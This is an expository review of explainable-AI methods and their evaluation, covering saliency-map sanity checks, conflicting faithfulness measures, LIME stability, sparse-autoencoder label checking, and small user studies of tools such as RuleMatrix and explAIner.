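Ming and colleagues don't report the list's accuracy. It would be 70% if none of the disagreements were network errors, and 88% if all of them were. If disagreements and errors were unrelated, k would be about 2. k is probably higher, because both tend to occur near the boundary between the classes, where a small difference changes the output.

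RuleMatrix displays the fidelity of every rule, so users can see where not to rely on the list. This works well if the disagreements with the network are concentrated in a few rules. But if all 22 rules had a fidelity of about 91%, every one would be marked green, and users could not tell for which patients the rules and the network disagreed. The blood pressure rule would also be marked green at the first hospital, with a fidelity of 100%, because fidelity measures only agreement with the network. And when fidelity is low, users have reason to distrust a rule but are not given a better one.

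### Heatmaps from networks that have learned nothing

A heatmap doesn't produce outputs that researchers can compare with the network's, so they need other tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started with the minimal requirement that a network's heatmaps should change if its weights change completely.

In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working back from the output towards the input, and recomputed the heatmaps at each step. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They compared this network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

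Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps barely changed when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

For two other methods, Integrated Gradients and the product of input and gradient, randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores almost immediately, but the outline of the object stayed visible. With handwritten digits, this happens because the background pixels are 0. Multiplying them by any gradient gives zero, so even an untrained network produces a heatmap in the shape of the digit.

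This matters for explAIner's misread 7. Adebayo and colleagues note that a common version of LRP is equivalent to multiplying input by gradient in networks that turn negative sums into 0 and add no constants. The small network used earlier to explain LRP is one of these. Its gradients are 5.5 for the bar and 3.5 for the stem, and both inputs are 1, so the products are 5.5 and 3.5, the same relevances that LRP gave. An LRP card that outlines a 7 is therefore little evidence that the network has learned to look at the right features. The signs and sizes of the scores within the outline are more informative.

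A method can pass the sanity checks without being faithful, since a heatmap can depend on the network's weights and still be misleading. Whether a method fails may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks on which Guided Backpropagation did as well as plain gradients in a modified version of the test. The checks are still used, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes them in a reporting checklist, along with measures of faithfulness and stability.

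### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

A more demanding test removes features and records how the output changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the change that occurs. The other two apply to a selected set of features:

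- **Sufficiency** is the fall in output when only the selected features remain. A small fall is good.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in output when the selected features are removed. A large fall is good.

In this invented example, a network rates a film review that contains the words "truly", "superb" and "brilliant".

| Words the network receives | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- |
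| truly, superb, brilliant | 0.9 |
| superb | 0.6 |
| truly, brilliant | 0.9 |
| truly | 0.2 |
| superb, brilliant | 0.6 |

One explanation selects "superb" and another selects "truly". "Superb" scores better on sufficiency (a fall of 0.3 against 0.7), but "truly" scores better on comprehensiveness (a fall of 0.3 against 0) because "brilliant" can replace "superb". Both results are correct. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure must be justified by what the explanation is for.

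The way researchers remove a feature also matters. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven heatmap methods on a transformer that classified breast MRI scans. They deleted patches of each scan in order of importance and measured the area under the network's confidence curve. A smaller area means the heatmap found influential patches sooner. The table gives the results for three of the methods and a random order.

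| Order of deletion | Patches painted black | Patches excluded from attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all three methods look about as bad as a random order. The network's training data had no such patches, so they probably disrupted its output wherever they were. Excluding patches from the attention calculation avoids this problem, and all three methods then beat the random order.

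Poolpol and colleagues also found that most of the methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant case, although their test results differed widely. A heatmap that looks right to a doctor may therefore still be unfaithful. Many people rely on that kind of judgement. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and 24% had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it.

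*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Across 30 randomly chosen sales series, masking inputs in order of attribution degraded forecasts far faster than masking them at random. However, a random order is easy to beat. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) set a harder test for SHAP, a widely used attribution method, by changing 116 features inside a language model and comparing the effects with the SHAP scores. For a linear classifier, the scores had a correlation of 0.26 with how much each feature mattered, which a chart would show as the length of a bar, but practically none with the direction of the feature's effect, which it would show as the bar's sign.

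### LIME's changing answers

Because LIME samples at random, its explanation of the same prediction can change from one run to the next. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, warn that users often miss this because they run the method only once. They propose two indices based on repeated runs. One measures how consistently the runs select the same features, and the other measures whether a feature's coefficient stays the same. For example, two runs might select age, blood pressure and cholesterol, while a third selects age, blood pressure and sex. One pair of runs then shares all three features and the other two pairs share two of the three, so the first index, which averages these overlaps, is 78%.

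More samples make LIME more stable, but the number needed depends on how many parts the input has. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing a page into patches when explaining a network that sorts scanned documents. The rank correlation between repeated runs, their measure of stability, was 0.43 and 0.79 for two standard methods designed for photographs, 0.93 for boxes around blocks of text, and 0.98 for a coarse grid of 16 rectangles.

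The grid gave the most stable explanation, but the text boxes did better in faithfulness tests, which deleted or restored patches in order of importance. Quickshift, one of the standard methods, came second of nine in the deletion test but last in the insertion test. Telnoff and colleagues masked patches in black, so the network's confidence may have fallen sharply whichever patches they hid, as in the MRI study.

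The division into patches can also hide a flaw in the network. Earlier studies found that networks trained on these documents often rely on identification codes printed on the page. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the other standard method, the code was among the top five patches in only 5 of these 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. This comparison favours the text boxes, because it includes only documents where they ranked the code first. Still, a developer who saw only the SLIC heatmap would probably have missed the codes in those 10 documents.

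### DECODE: checking the labels of features

Language models not only write most of the labels for sparse-autoencoder features but also score them. DECODE brings people back into this process. Kim and colleagues applied it to 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, each with labels from three language models and three scores per label. The user works through three stages:

1. **Compare similar features.** One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had a feature of its own. Each label was accurate by itself, so the arbitrary split became visible only when an expert compared the two.
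2. **Compare the labels with the texts that activate the feature.** The system also shows where the three labels agree.
3. **Find the source of a bad label.** The label may have missed a pattern in the spelling or the context, or the feature may be noise, with no coherent pattern to describe.

At each stage, the system suggests features to inspect, and a classifier learns from the user's decisions and labels the rest.

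Three experts completed the process in about two hours each, and each made between 138 and 168 decisions. In their results, 45% to 51% of the features had good labels and 43% to 46% were noise. If this is right, better labelling would not help much, and developers should retrain the autoencoder instead.

To check the results, one author categorised 233 features with help from a language model. The table uses macro-F1, which measures how completely and precisely a method identifies each category, then averages the results across categories. A perfect score is 1.

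| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert and the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| One expert's manual decisions only | 0.60–0.65 |
| The classifier's decisions only | 0.23–0.29 |

People were much better than the classifier at categorising features. At least one expert had categorised each of the 233 features by hand, so the combined score of 0.62 measures human judgement and doesn't apply to the other 16,151 features. The system had picked many of the 233 because they were difficult, and the classifier may do better on the others. But the estimate that nearly half the features are noise depends on the classifier. Among the features the experts categorised by hand, which were not a random sample, only 18% to 24% were noise. Kim and colleagues emphasise that all three experts' results agreed on the main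 problem, but the experts' classifiers used the same kinds of data and could share a bias.

The study gives better evidence that automatic scores miss bad features. The scores alone identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set, while the experts identified 67% to 87% in their sessions. But the experts recognised only 55% to 75% of the well-labelled features, compared with 84% for the scores. The order in which experts read the material may also matter. One expert read the labels before the texts and later reversed three decisions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring on the labels.

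### ExCritique: checking explanations written by a model

Some models explain themselves in words. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, present a system for examining thousands of such explanations from models that answer questions about images. It shows the distributions of three automatic scores, lets the user filter by any combination of them, and displays the evidence behind each score:

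- **Visual Fidelity** is the share of the explanation's visual claims that a second model confirms from the image.
- **Contrastiveness** measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer rather than the alternatives.
- **Concept Attribution** is the share of relevant objects in the image that the explanation mentions.

In one example, a model wrongly described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic instead of competitive. Concept Attribution was a perfect 1.0 because the explanation mentioned both animals, so a user who saw only that score would have missed the error. The explanation supported "symbiotic" with a strength of 0.915 and "competitive" with 0.995, so Contrastiveness was 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) = 0.48.

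Sixteen people with experience in machine learning spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style tool that had the same information but no interactive filters. They flagged an average of 2.44 possible problems when using ExCritique and 1.69 when using the spreadsheet (p = 0.04). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 1.47, so the true benefit could be very small. Nobody verified the flagged problems, so some may have been false alarms. Participants felt they understood the explanations and scores better with ExCritique, but rated its usability slightly lower, at 69.7 against 72.5 out of 100.

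Even a verified explanation of this kind might not be faithful. The model in the study chose an answer and then wrote an explanation for it. The three scores compare that explanation with the image and the possible answers, but not with the computation that produced the answer. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between an explanation and a prediction doesn't establish faithfulness.

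### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use models they can read instead. A surrogate that matched the network on every input could replace it. Any other surrogate is wrong about some inputs, and users may not know which. With a readable model, the explanation is the computation itself, so the two can't differ. Rudin also disputes the view that readable models must be less accurate, provided the data have meaningful columns.

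The diabetes case suits this argument well. Even the best original network was only about four percentage points more accurate than predicting that every woman was healthy. SBRL, the rule learner in RuleMatrix, is partly Rudin's work. A hospital could train it on the true diagnoses and use the resulting rule list as its model. There would then be no separate network for the list to misrepresent, though the list might still be too long to read comfortably.

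Ming and colleagues had already answered this kind of argument in 2018, when they wrote that readable models rarely matched the best performance, whereas a separate explanation leaves the network's accuracy intact. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease results partly support this, since their network was far more accurate than a tree trained directly on the records. But the tree they extracted from the network came within 2.7 points of the network's accuracy. A hospital willing to accept that loss could use the extracted tree to make the predictions, and the explanations would then be exact.

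A better reply is that for many models, nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent. Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues prefer readable models where feasible, but accept that explanations after training are often the only tools available for large language models. An auditor may also have to examine a network that someone else has already deployed. Neither reason applies to a hospital choosing a new model for a table of patient measurements. It can first train a rule list on the true diagnoses, and consider a network only if the list is clearly less accurate.

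## How the makers of these systems have tested them

A faithful explanation doesn't help someone who misreads it, so RuleMatrix and explAIner also test their systems on people. Each study had nine participants, but the two were otherwise very different.

| | RuleMatrix (2018) | explAIner (2019) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Aged 22 to 30, including six graduate students in computer science | Two model novices, two model users, five model developers |
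| Preparation | 15-minute tutorial, 5 minutes of free use | Interview and a quick introduction |
| Session | 12 tasks with right and wrong answers | About an hour of thinking aloud beside a member of the team |
| Data | Diabetes records | Handwritten digits |
| What the team recorded | Correct answers, time, opinions | Comments, audio, screen |
| Comparison with another tool | None | None |

### Reading a rule list

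Ming and colleagues taught the participants to use RuleMatrix on the iris data, then switched to a neural network trained on the Pima diabetes data. The display showed 20 rules with one to three conditions each. Each participant did two tasks of each of six kinds. One kind had two parts, so each person gave 14 answers, for a total of 126.

| Question | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Which text best describes this rule? | 16 of 18 |
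| Which of these rules is in the list? | 18 of 18 |
| Which highlighted rule represents the network most reliably? | 17 of 18 |
| Which highlighted rule has the largest support? | 17 of 18 |
| Under which highlighted rule is the network most likely to be wrong? | 17 of 18 |
| What would the network predict for this patient? | 18 of 18 |
| Which rule did you use for that prediction? | 17 of 18 |

The participants got 120 answers right, or 95%. Guessing among four options would get about a quarter right, so they could clearly read the display after 20 minutes of preparation. The 12 tasks took them 14 minutes and 43 seconds on average, or a little over a minute each. Checking which rules were in the list took longer because it meant comparing several rules and features.

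Some of the questions mainly test whether participants have learned what the symbols mean. For example, a participant can find the rule that represents the network most reliably just by comparing the fidelity numbers. The question about the network's errors is more informative because participants answer it by reading the striped boxes, which compare the network's predictions with the true labels. A participant who reads them correctly has learned something true about the network.

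The question about a single patient comes closest to testing whether people understand the network, and everyone answered it correctly. But each participant saw only two patients, and following the rules gives the right answer whenever the rules agree with the network. If the rules' fidelity was about the same as in the diabetes case, even a participant who followed them perfectly would sometimes be wrong about the network. RuleMatrix also displays the network's own prediction when a user types in a patient's values, and Ming and colleagues don't say whether participants were allowed to do this. A harder test would hide the display and ask people to predict the network's output for many new patients.

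The study also doesn't show that RuleMatrix is better than a printed list of the same rules, because no participant used one. Both wrong answers to the first question came from misreading the direction of an inequality, and Ming and colleagues conclude from them that text is less intuitive than graphics for showing intervals. But the task was to match a picture to a text, so it can't show how well people would do with the text alone.

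The participants were also not the domain experts for whom Ming and colleagues had designed the system. Computer science students know IF-THEN-ELSE statements from programming, yet one participant had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule must hold at once. A doctor might find this harder, but could judge whether a rule makes medical sense, which none of the questions required.

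Nine people are also too few to rule out that many others would struggle. If 28% of similar people couldn't use the display at all, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

Most participants found the ways of expanding, highlighting and filtering rules "useful and intuitive". One liked being able to look up his own hypotheses in the rules and see how much data supported them. Two others wanted a search function for the same purpose.

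### An hour with explAIner

Spinner and colleagues used pair analytics, in which a member of the team sits with each participant, explains what the system can do and suggests the next task. Each session began with an interview about the participant's experience and expectations. The participant then took control of the system and worked through understanding, diagnosis and refinement while thinking aloud. In a second interview, the participant compared the session with those expectations.

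The two novices were doctoral students in computer science who had never built a neural network. The two model users, also doctoral students, analysed linguistic data. Two of the five developers worked in industry and the other three were students. All five knew TensorBoard.

All nine participants were very positive about the system. They all liked provenance tracking and said they would use it to communicate their results. The novices and model users mainly wanted to justify decisions with it, while the developers wanted to exchange findings with colleagues. Opinions on the refinement view were mixed, and three participants doubted that a tool could offer improvements at the click of a button.

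In a supplement to the paper, Spinner and colleagues list the comments of each participant. These are some of the most frequent:

| Comment | Participants (of nine) |
| --- | --- |
| Show a simpler graph of the model | 6 |
| I don't trust the explainers' results | 6 |
| Include standard metrics in the diagnosis view | 6 |
| Show how the explainers work | 4 |
| Explain several samples at once | 4 |
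| Too complex for beginners | 4 |

The comments come from open conversations, so participants may have had problems they didn't mention, and the true numbers could be higher.

Most participants wanted to see a simpler graph before TensorBoard's detailed graph of operations. Some developers said they wouldn't need a graph for a model they had built themselves and would rather see the code.

The participants' distrust of the explainers is harder to interpret. Both novices and four of the five developers distrusted them, but neither of the model users did. All four people who asked to see how the explainers work were among those who distrusted them. Spinner and colleagues treat this distrust as a problem that more guidance and better descriptions could reduce. But the participants had good reason for it, since one popular heatmap method had already failed the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues.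 A better description might make users more confident in such a method without making its heatmaps any more faithful.

This kind of study is good at finding faults in an interface but gives much weaker evidence that the system helps. The participants gave their opinions to a member of the team that had built explAIner, and people tend to be polite in that situation. Novelty can also make a tool seem better than it is. Spinner and colleagues write in their abstract that the evaluation confirms the system "leads to an informed machine learning process", but they report no measure of whether the participants diagnosed the networks correctly or improved them.

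Another stated aim of the study was to find out whether the framework behind explAIner already covered the improvements that participants asked for. It nearly always did. For example, requests for more data, different parameters or another architecture all counted as transition functions. But the framework is so general that it is hard to think of a request it wouldn't cover, so this result is weak evidence that the framework is useful.

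### Small studies are the norm

Nine participants is more than the median of six in the 71 experiments examined by Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2021) in *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning*. The experiments were published from 2012 to 2020 and include those on RuleMatrix and explAIner. (El-Assady also helped to build explAIner.) A few large studies, one with 199 people, raised the mean to 16. In 65% of the experiments, the researchers collected only qualitative feedback, such as interviews and observations. In 35%, they did not report how they had trained the participants.

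The field as a whole probably does worse than these figures suggest, because the survey covered only papers that had tested a system on people. Papers were most often excluded because their authors had made up the use cases without feedback from experts or had reported case studies that ignored human factors.

The experiments often did not measure the property that had motivated the system. Only ten of the 71 experiments measured interpretability, which Sperrle and colleagues define as whether users can understand why a system behaves as it does. Another 21 papers, including the one on RuleMatrix, gave interpretability as a motive but did not measure it. This classification is slightly unfair to RuleMatrix, since two of the questions in its experiment were about the network's behaviour. Seven experiments measured whether users trusted the model, and four measured whether they trusted the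 explanations.

None of the 71 measured whether the explanations were faithful to the model. Ming and colleagues measured how often their rule lists agreed with the networks, but separately from the user study. An experiment with users could include deliberately wrong explanations and count how many people notice them. That would show whether a display helps people detect a bad explanation or just makes every explanation look convincing.

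Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, reach similar conclusions from a different selection of papers. They collected 414 papers on visualization for machine learning, narrowed them to 76 that stressed the role of human expertise, and studied 52 of those for two to three hours each. The papers they studied included those on RuleMatrix, ActiVis, LSTMVis and Summit.

| Type of evaluation | Papers (of 52) |
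| --- | --- |
| Case study or usage scenario | 52 |
| Users' opinions | 34 |
| Performance of an algorithm | 10 |
| Users' performance on tasks | 8 |

RuleMatrix is one of the eight that measured how well users performed. For all its weaknesses, its study was therefore more rigorous than most.

### Who takes part, and on which data

Subramonyam and Hullman found that in 40 of 52 papers, the team had consulted experts when designing its system. Most of these experts came from machine learning. Domain experts such as doctors took part much less often, and only five papers involved both groups. In three papers, the authors themselves were the experts.

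Domain experts are hard to recruit, and a team needs a lot of their time. La Rosa and colleagues suggest this as one reason so few systems are designed for end users. Designers have to learn the medicine or finance through long exchanges with specialists, which is costly and slows the work down. Students are easier to find and can test whether a chart is readable, but not whether a doctor would change a treatment because of it.

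Teams that find experts often consult them during the design and later ask the same people to evaluate the result. This can work well for fixing details, since the experts know what the system is supposed to do. But they have had months to learn the display and may have requested the features they are judging. A first-time user could have much more trouble with it.

Users of these systems often need more knowledge than the papers indicate. Subramonyam and Hullman describe a scenario in which a domain expert unfamiliar with complex models uses a tool that requires reading residuals and parameter weights. Almost none of the 52 papers they reviewed stated what users had to know.

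Another problem is that the papers relied heavily on standard datasets, most often ImageNet (nine papers), CIFAR-10 (seven), handwritten digits from MNIST (six) and the UCI collection (six), which includes the iris data. Familiar datasets make it easy to check whether a display works. If a map of handwritten digits puts some 3s among the 5s, everyone can see why. But researchers have known for years that networks confuse these digits, so rediscovering this doesn't show that the tool can find an unknown fault.

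The CNNVis paper had already reported that MNIST was good for verification but too simple to give much insight into diagnosing and refining a model. Spinner and colleagues nevertheless tested explAIner on the same handwritten digits. Their participants could easily judge whether a heatmap highlighted the right part of a 7, but a developer working on an unfamiliar problem may not know what the heatmap should highlight.

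### From an insight to a better model

Many papers argue that a display helps people improve a model. To examine this claim, Subramonyam and Hullman recorded what happened after each insight described in the 52 papers. They separated actions people had taken, such as retraining a network, from actions people could take.

| What the paper reports | Papers (of 52) |
| --- | --- |
| Any action, carried out or only suggested | 42 |
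| An action that someone carried out | 27 |
| An action that an expert carried out | 15 |
| The effect of an action on the model or its training | 19 |

About half of the papers describe at least one real change, but in 12 of those 27, only the authors made it. Ming and colleagues, for example, oversampled difficult patients and raised the accuracy on the diabetes data. Nearly two thirds of the papers give no concrete evidence that the system affected a model.

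Some of the reported effects are substantial. An expert who used CNNVis added batch normalization, a technique that stabilises training, and reduced the network's error by 9%. Users of another system made a model much smaller while keeping its accuracy about the same. These results are better evidence than a statement that a tool seems useful.

Successful examples still don't show how much of the improvement is due to the display. An expert in neural networks might have tried batch normalization without it. To find out, researchers would need to know what similar experts achieve in the same time with their usual tools. Subramonyam and Hullman call a successful example an existence proof, since it shows that a system can help at least once, but not that it helps on average.

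The number of failed attempts matters too. If a team examines 20 models with its system, finds something useful in two, and describes those two in detail, readers would expect the system to help far more often than one time in ten. Papers rarely report how long the authors searched for their examples. LSTMVis is an exception, because Strobelt and colleagues mentioned that they had explored many analyses before choosing the ones in the paper, though they didn't make clear whether they had needed such a long search to find good examples.

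Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that authors report this effort, along with the time users need to learn a system, the mistakes they make, and the model's performance before and after each change. Reporting this would take little work compared with building the system. They caution that they haven't tested whether it would improve research.

### A more favourable reading

Other surveys are much more positive. La Rosa and colleagues call the advantages of the 67 systems they surveyed "undeniable" and write that the systems help experts design, understand and correct models. Xing and colleagues, who coded 184 systems in their 2026 survey, find clear evidence of their merit.

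Many separate teams, working with different kinds of networks, have reported that people using their systems found and fixed problems. Those people probably would not all have done as well without a display. Some faults are also obvious once seen, such as a layer whose neurons never activate or a group of mislabeled training images, and a developer who finds and corrects one doesn't need a controlled experiment to know that it was real.

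A survey that codes papers can be no more reliable than those papers. If 27 papers report that someone changed a model, the survey shows that such reports are common, but not that the changes were good or that people would have missed them with a simpler tool. Adding more papers doesn't solve this, because authors have little reason to publish a case study in which their system found nothing.

La Rosa and colleagues also point out that only six of the 67 systems support verification as well as exploration. With the rest, a user can notice a pattern and form a hypothesis but gets little help in testing it. Case studies may therefore contain many plausible insights that nobody has checked. LSTMVis had to check its insights outside the tool it presents.

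### Why makers prefer case studies with experts

Timed tasks like those in the RuleMatrix study need questions whose answers the researchers already know, but visual analytics is most useful when nobody knows the answer yet. A developer whose network fails for an unknown reason has to decide what to look at, follow up on something odd, and recognise when it matters. A set of 12 short questions, such as which rule has the largest support, barely tests these skills.

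Sperrle and colleagues give further reasons why large experiments can be impractical. Few people may have the necessary expertise. Researchers can test part of a system on many non-experts instead, but they then have to be careful about applying the results to experts. Some fields also have no correct result to compare with. For example, two historians who sort the same documents into topics may reasonably want different topics.

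Finding a fair comparison is also difficult. ATMSeer lets users control the automatic search for a good model. Its developers could find only existing systems that would have been drastically worse, so they observed 13 people using ATMSeer instead. Nine said they would consider a familiar model even if an unfamiliar one performed better. This is useful for designers of such tools to know, and a test of speed and accuracy might not have revealed it.

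Open-ended observation can also uncover problems with the whole approach. In a 2019 study that Sperrle and colleagues describe, Hohman and colleagues let participants explore models for datasets they chose. The participants eagerly looked for reasons for what an explanation showed without first asking whether it was correct. explAIner's participants were more sceptical, at least when they talked about explainers in general. Neither study measured how often people accepted wrong explanations, but both gave good reason to do so.

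These are strong arguments for case studies, but they don't justify every conclusion that authors draw from such studies. A case study with two experts can show how those experts used a system and where they got stuck, but not that a certain kind of display improves models in general. Subramonyam and Hullman object to exploratory work only when papers present it as proof that combining human knowledge with machine learning succeeds.

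Researchers can also add an independent check to an open-ended task. In three studies by El-Assady and others, experts used an interactive system to improve topic models, which group documents by subject, and were free to pursue whatever seemed important to them. Other people then rated the original and improved models without knowing which was which. In a similar study of explAIner, developers could spend an hour trying to repair a network, and researchers could then measure its accuracy on data the developers hadn't seen.

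Longer studies give the novelty of a tool time to wear off and let users work on questions they care about. In one, five experts worked with researchers for four months on predicting diabetes from patient records, meeting regularly to design the system together. In another, clinical researchers studied the progression of type 1 diabetes in four workshops over a year. However, users in such projects have also helped to design the tool, so they are not independent judges of it.

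### Recent systems

The studies have not become much larger since these surveys. The table shows how many people tested seven systems for experts or practitioners.

| System | Participants |
| --- | --- |
| SuRE (2022) | 7 banking practitioners |
| RuleExplorer (2024) | 6 experts |
| iNNspector (described in 2024) | 4 people |
| ConceptViz (2025) | 12 computer science students |
| XALIGN (2026) | 3 specialists |
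| DECODE (2026) | 3 experts |
| ExCritique (2026) | 16 people with machine-learning experience |

The median number of participants across the seven systems is six, the same as in the survey by Sperrle and colleagues. Seven systems are not a representative sample, but there is no sign among them that larger tests have become normal. Tests of teaching tools have been larger, because their makers can recruit non-experts. Transformer Explainer was tested with 90 participants and PatchLens with 61.

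Kathirgamanathan and colleagues tested XALIGN with only three specialists. They asked whether the specialists understood why the model made a prediction, and only one agreed. That answer is more informative than whether they liked the system, but with three people, a single changed answer would turn a minority into a majority. People can also misjudge their own understanding, so the one who agreed may have understood no more than the others.

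DECODE's makers also tested it with three experts, but they checked the experts' decisions against a reference set. The result therefore measures how well the experts recognised good and bad labels, rather than what they thought of the interface. A study in which three people do a task with a checkable result can provide better evidence than one in which 12 people rate a system from 1 to 5.

### Use outside the papers

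People who keep using a system in their own work provide another kind of evidence, because they have no reason to be polite to its makers and will stop if it wastes their time. The Facebook data scientist who tried ActiVis on her own classifier is an early example. HyperTendril, which helps developers search for good model settings, was installed at an AI research company, where its makers recorded how people used it for four months and then interviewed the three most active users. These users said that adding their own knowledge had led to better models in less time. However, the most active users are probably the most satisfied, and people who had given up on the tool could have explained what was wrong with it.

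Public tools such as the Transformer Explainer website can reach far more people. Subramonyam and Hullman found a few papers that reported usage figures, such as page views. These numbers show interest, but they include visitors who left after a few seconds.

Praise in a study doesn't guarantee that people will use a tool, evidently because changing how they work is much harder than saying they would use it. All nine participants in the explAIner study were positive about the system, which Spinner and colleagues made publicly available, but five years later Spinner still considered explanation methods underused.

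Ming and colleagues put the materials for RuleMatrix online and expected doctors to use it for diagnosis and banks to use it to explain credit decisions. The clearest evidence of later use comes from research. In 2024, six years after RuleMatrix was published, Li and colleagues compared the rules from its extraction method with those from RuleExplorer, but they didn't ask anyone to work with the RuleMatrix display.

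## Controlled comparisons of what users learn

A display helps people understand a network only if they learn more from it than they would have another way. To test this, researchers need a measure of understanding and an alternative to compare the display with. They can measure at least four abilities. Suppose a doctor has spent an hour with a display of a network that classifies patients as ill or healthy.

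| Ability | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Predict the network's output | Describe new patients and ask how the network would classify them |
| Find its errors | Show some of its outputs and ask which are wrong |
| Explain its mechanism | Ask how the network gets from input to output |
| Rely on it appropriately | Count the right outputs the doctor accepts and the wrong ones the doctor overrules |

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Predicting a network's output includes predicting its mistakes, so a doctor who always names the correct illness will mispredict the network whenever it is wrong. Finding errors doesn't guarantee good decisions. If the network is right about 80 of 100 patients, a doctor who accepts every output gets 80 diagnoses right and finds no errors. A doctor who overrules 15 of the 20 wrong outputs, but also 20 of the right ones, gets at most 75 right.

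People's ratings of their own understanding are much easier to collect than test results, but they can be misleading. In a 90-person experiment by Cho and colleagues, people who had watched a video about transformers rated their understanding about as highly as people who had used Transformer Explainer, but scored significantly lower on a quiz. One viewer who had given a rating of 4 out of 5 said, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details."

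### Faster reading of rules

RuleMatrix puts all conditions on the same feature in one column and draws them as small charts. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) tested both design choices outside a full system of this kind. The study recruited 338 people online and analysed the answers of 303. Each person saw the same 18 rules in one of four displays: ordinary text, or aligned columns containing text, graphics, or both.

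The rules came from a diabetes dataset. Yuan and colleagues replaced the names of features such as age and body mass index with names of minerals, because participants in a pilot had answered from general knowledge about diabetes and hardly looked at the rules. In one task, participants had to find the most common prediction among the rules that fit a person, such as someone with high calcium. In the other, they had to find the most common value of a feature among the rules with a given prediction. Each task had five scored questions. People took about 40 seconds per question with ordinary text, and the table shows how the aligned displays differed from that.

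| Aligned display | Time saved, finding a prediction | Change in accuracy | Time saved, finding a value | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 18.4 s | +3 points | 7.4 s | 0 |
| Graphics | 19.4 s | +2 points | 11.5 s | −2 points |
| Text and graphics | 18.6 s | +2 points | 9.9 s | +1 point |

Alignment nearly halved the time for the first task. Graphics saved up to four more seconds on the second task but almost none on the first. Accuracy barely changed, but on the first task it was already close to 100% with ordinary text, leaving little room to improve. Harder questions might have revealed a difference.

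This is good evidence for the columns in RuleMatrix but weaker evidence for its histograms, which Yuan and colleagues did not test. Their rules were also unordered, whereas a RuleMatrix reader must find the first rule that fits instead of counting all those that do. Every question was about the rules themselves, so the experiment shows that people read aligned rules faster but does not test whether they can predict the model behind them.

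A richer display can have the opposite effect on speed. *FIPER* (Cappuccio, Fadda and colleagues, 2024) combines a rule for a single prediction with feature attributions. It lists the features in order of importance. Each feature has a bar showing its attribution, next to a chart of its values with the rule's interval highlighted. Fifteen master's students in data science compared FIPER with the rule as raw text and with an existing display that draws each condition as a block.

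Every student used all three versions, in varying order, on three credit applications. For each application they listed the features in the rule, picked out any conditions that didn't matter to the prediction, and named the condition that mattered most. That gave 405 answers. Students made fewer errors with FIPER but took longer. Ten of the 15 liked FIPER best, four preferred the blocks, and one preferred the raw text.

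Cappuccio and colleagues report no statistical test and no average error rate, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The comparison also favoured FIPER, because two of the three questions were about which conditions mattered and only FIPER displayed attributions. The students may have done better with FIPER because it gave them more information, not because charts are easier to read than text. Adding the same attributions to the text version would have separated the two explanations.

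### Predicting a network from LIME and SHAP

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues asked people to predict a model's outputs. They trained a small neural network to classify housing in Boston as low, medium or high in price, using five features, including the crime rate and the number of rooms. They gave LIME explanations to 24 people and SHAP explanations to 22, all with experience in data science or machine learning. As in the rule experiment, they gave the features neutral names, because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about crime and house prices.

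Participants first studied three explained examples, one from each price class. They then judged the correct class of two new homes and predicted the class the network would assign to each. The network misclassified both, so participants could not predict its output just by judging the price correctly. In a second round, they saw the same two homes with explanations of cases the network had misclassified and of counterfactuals, which are similar cases that end up in a different class.

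| | LIME, first round | LIME, second round | SHAP, first round | SHAP, second round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions of the network's output | 20 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 15 of 44 | 23 of 44 |
| People who gave both the correct class and the network's output | 4 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 7 of 22 | 12 of 22 |

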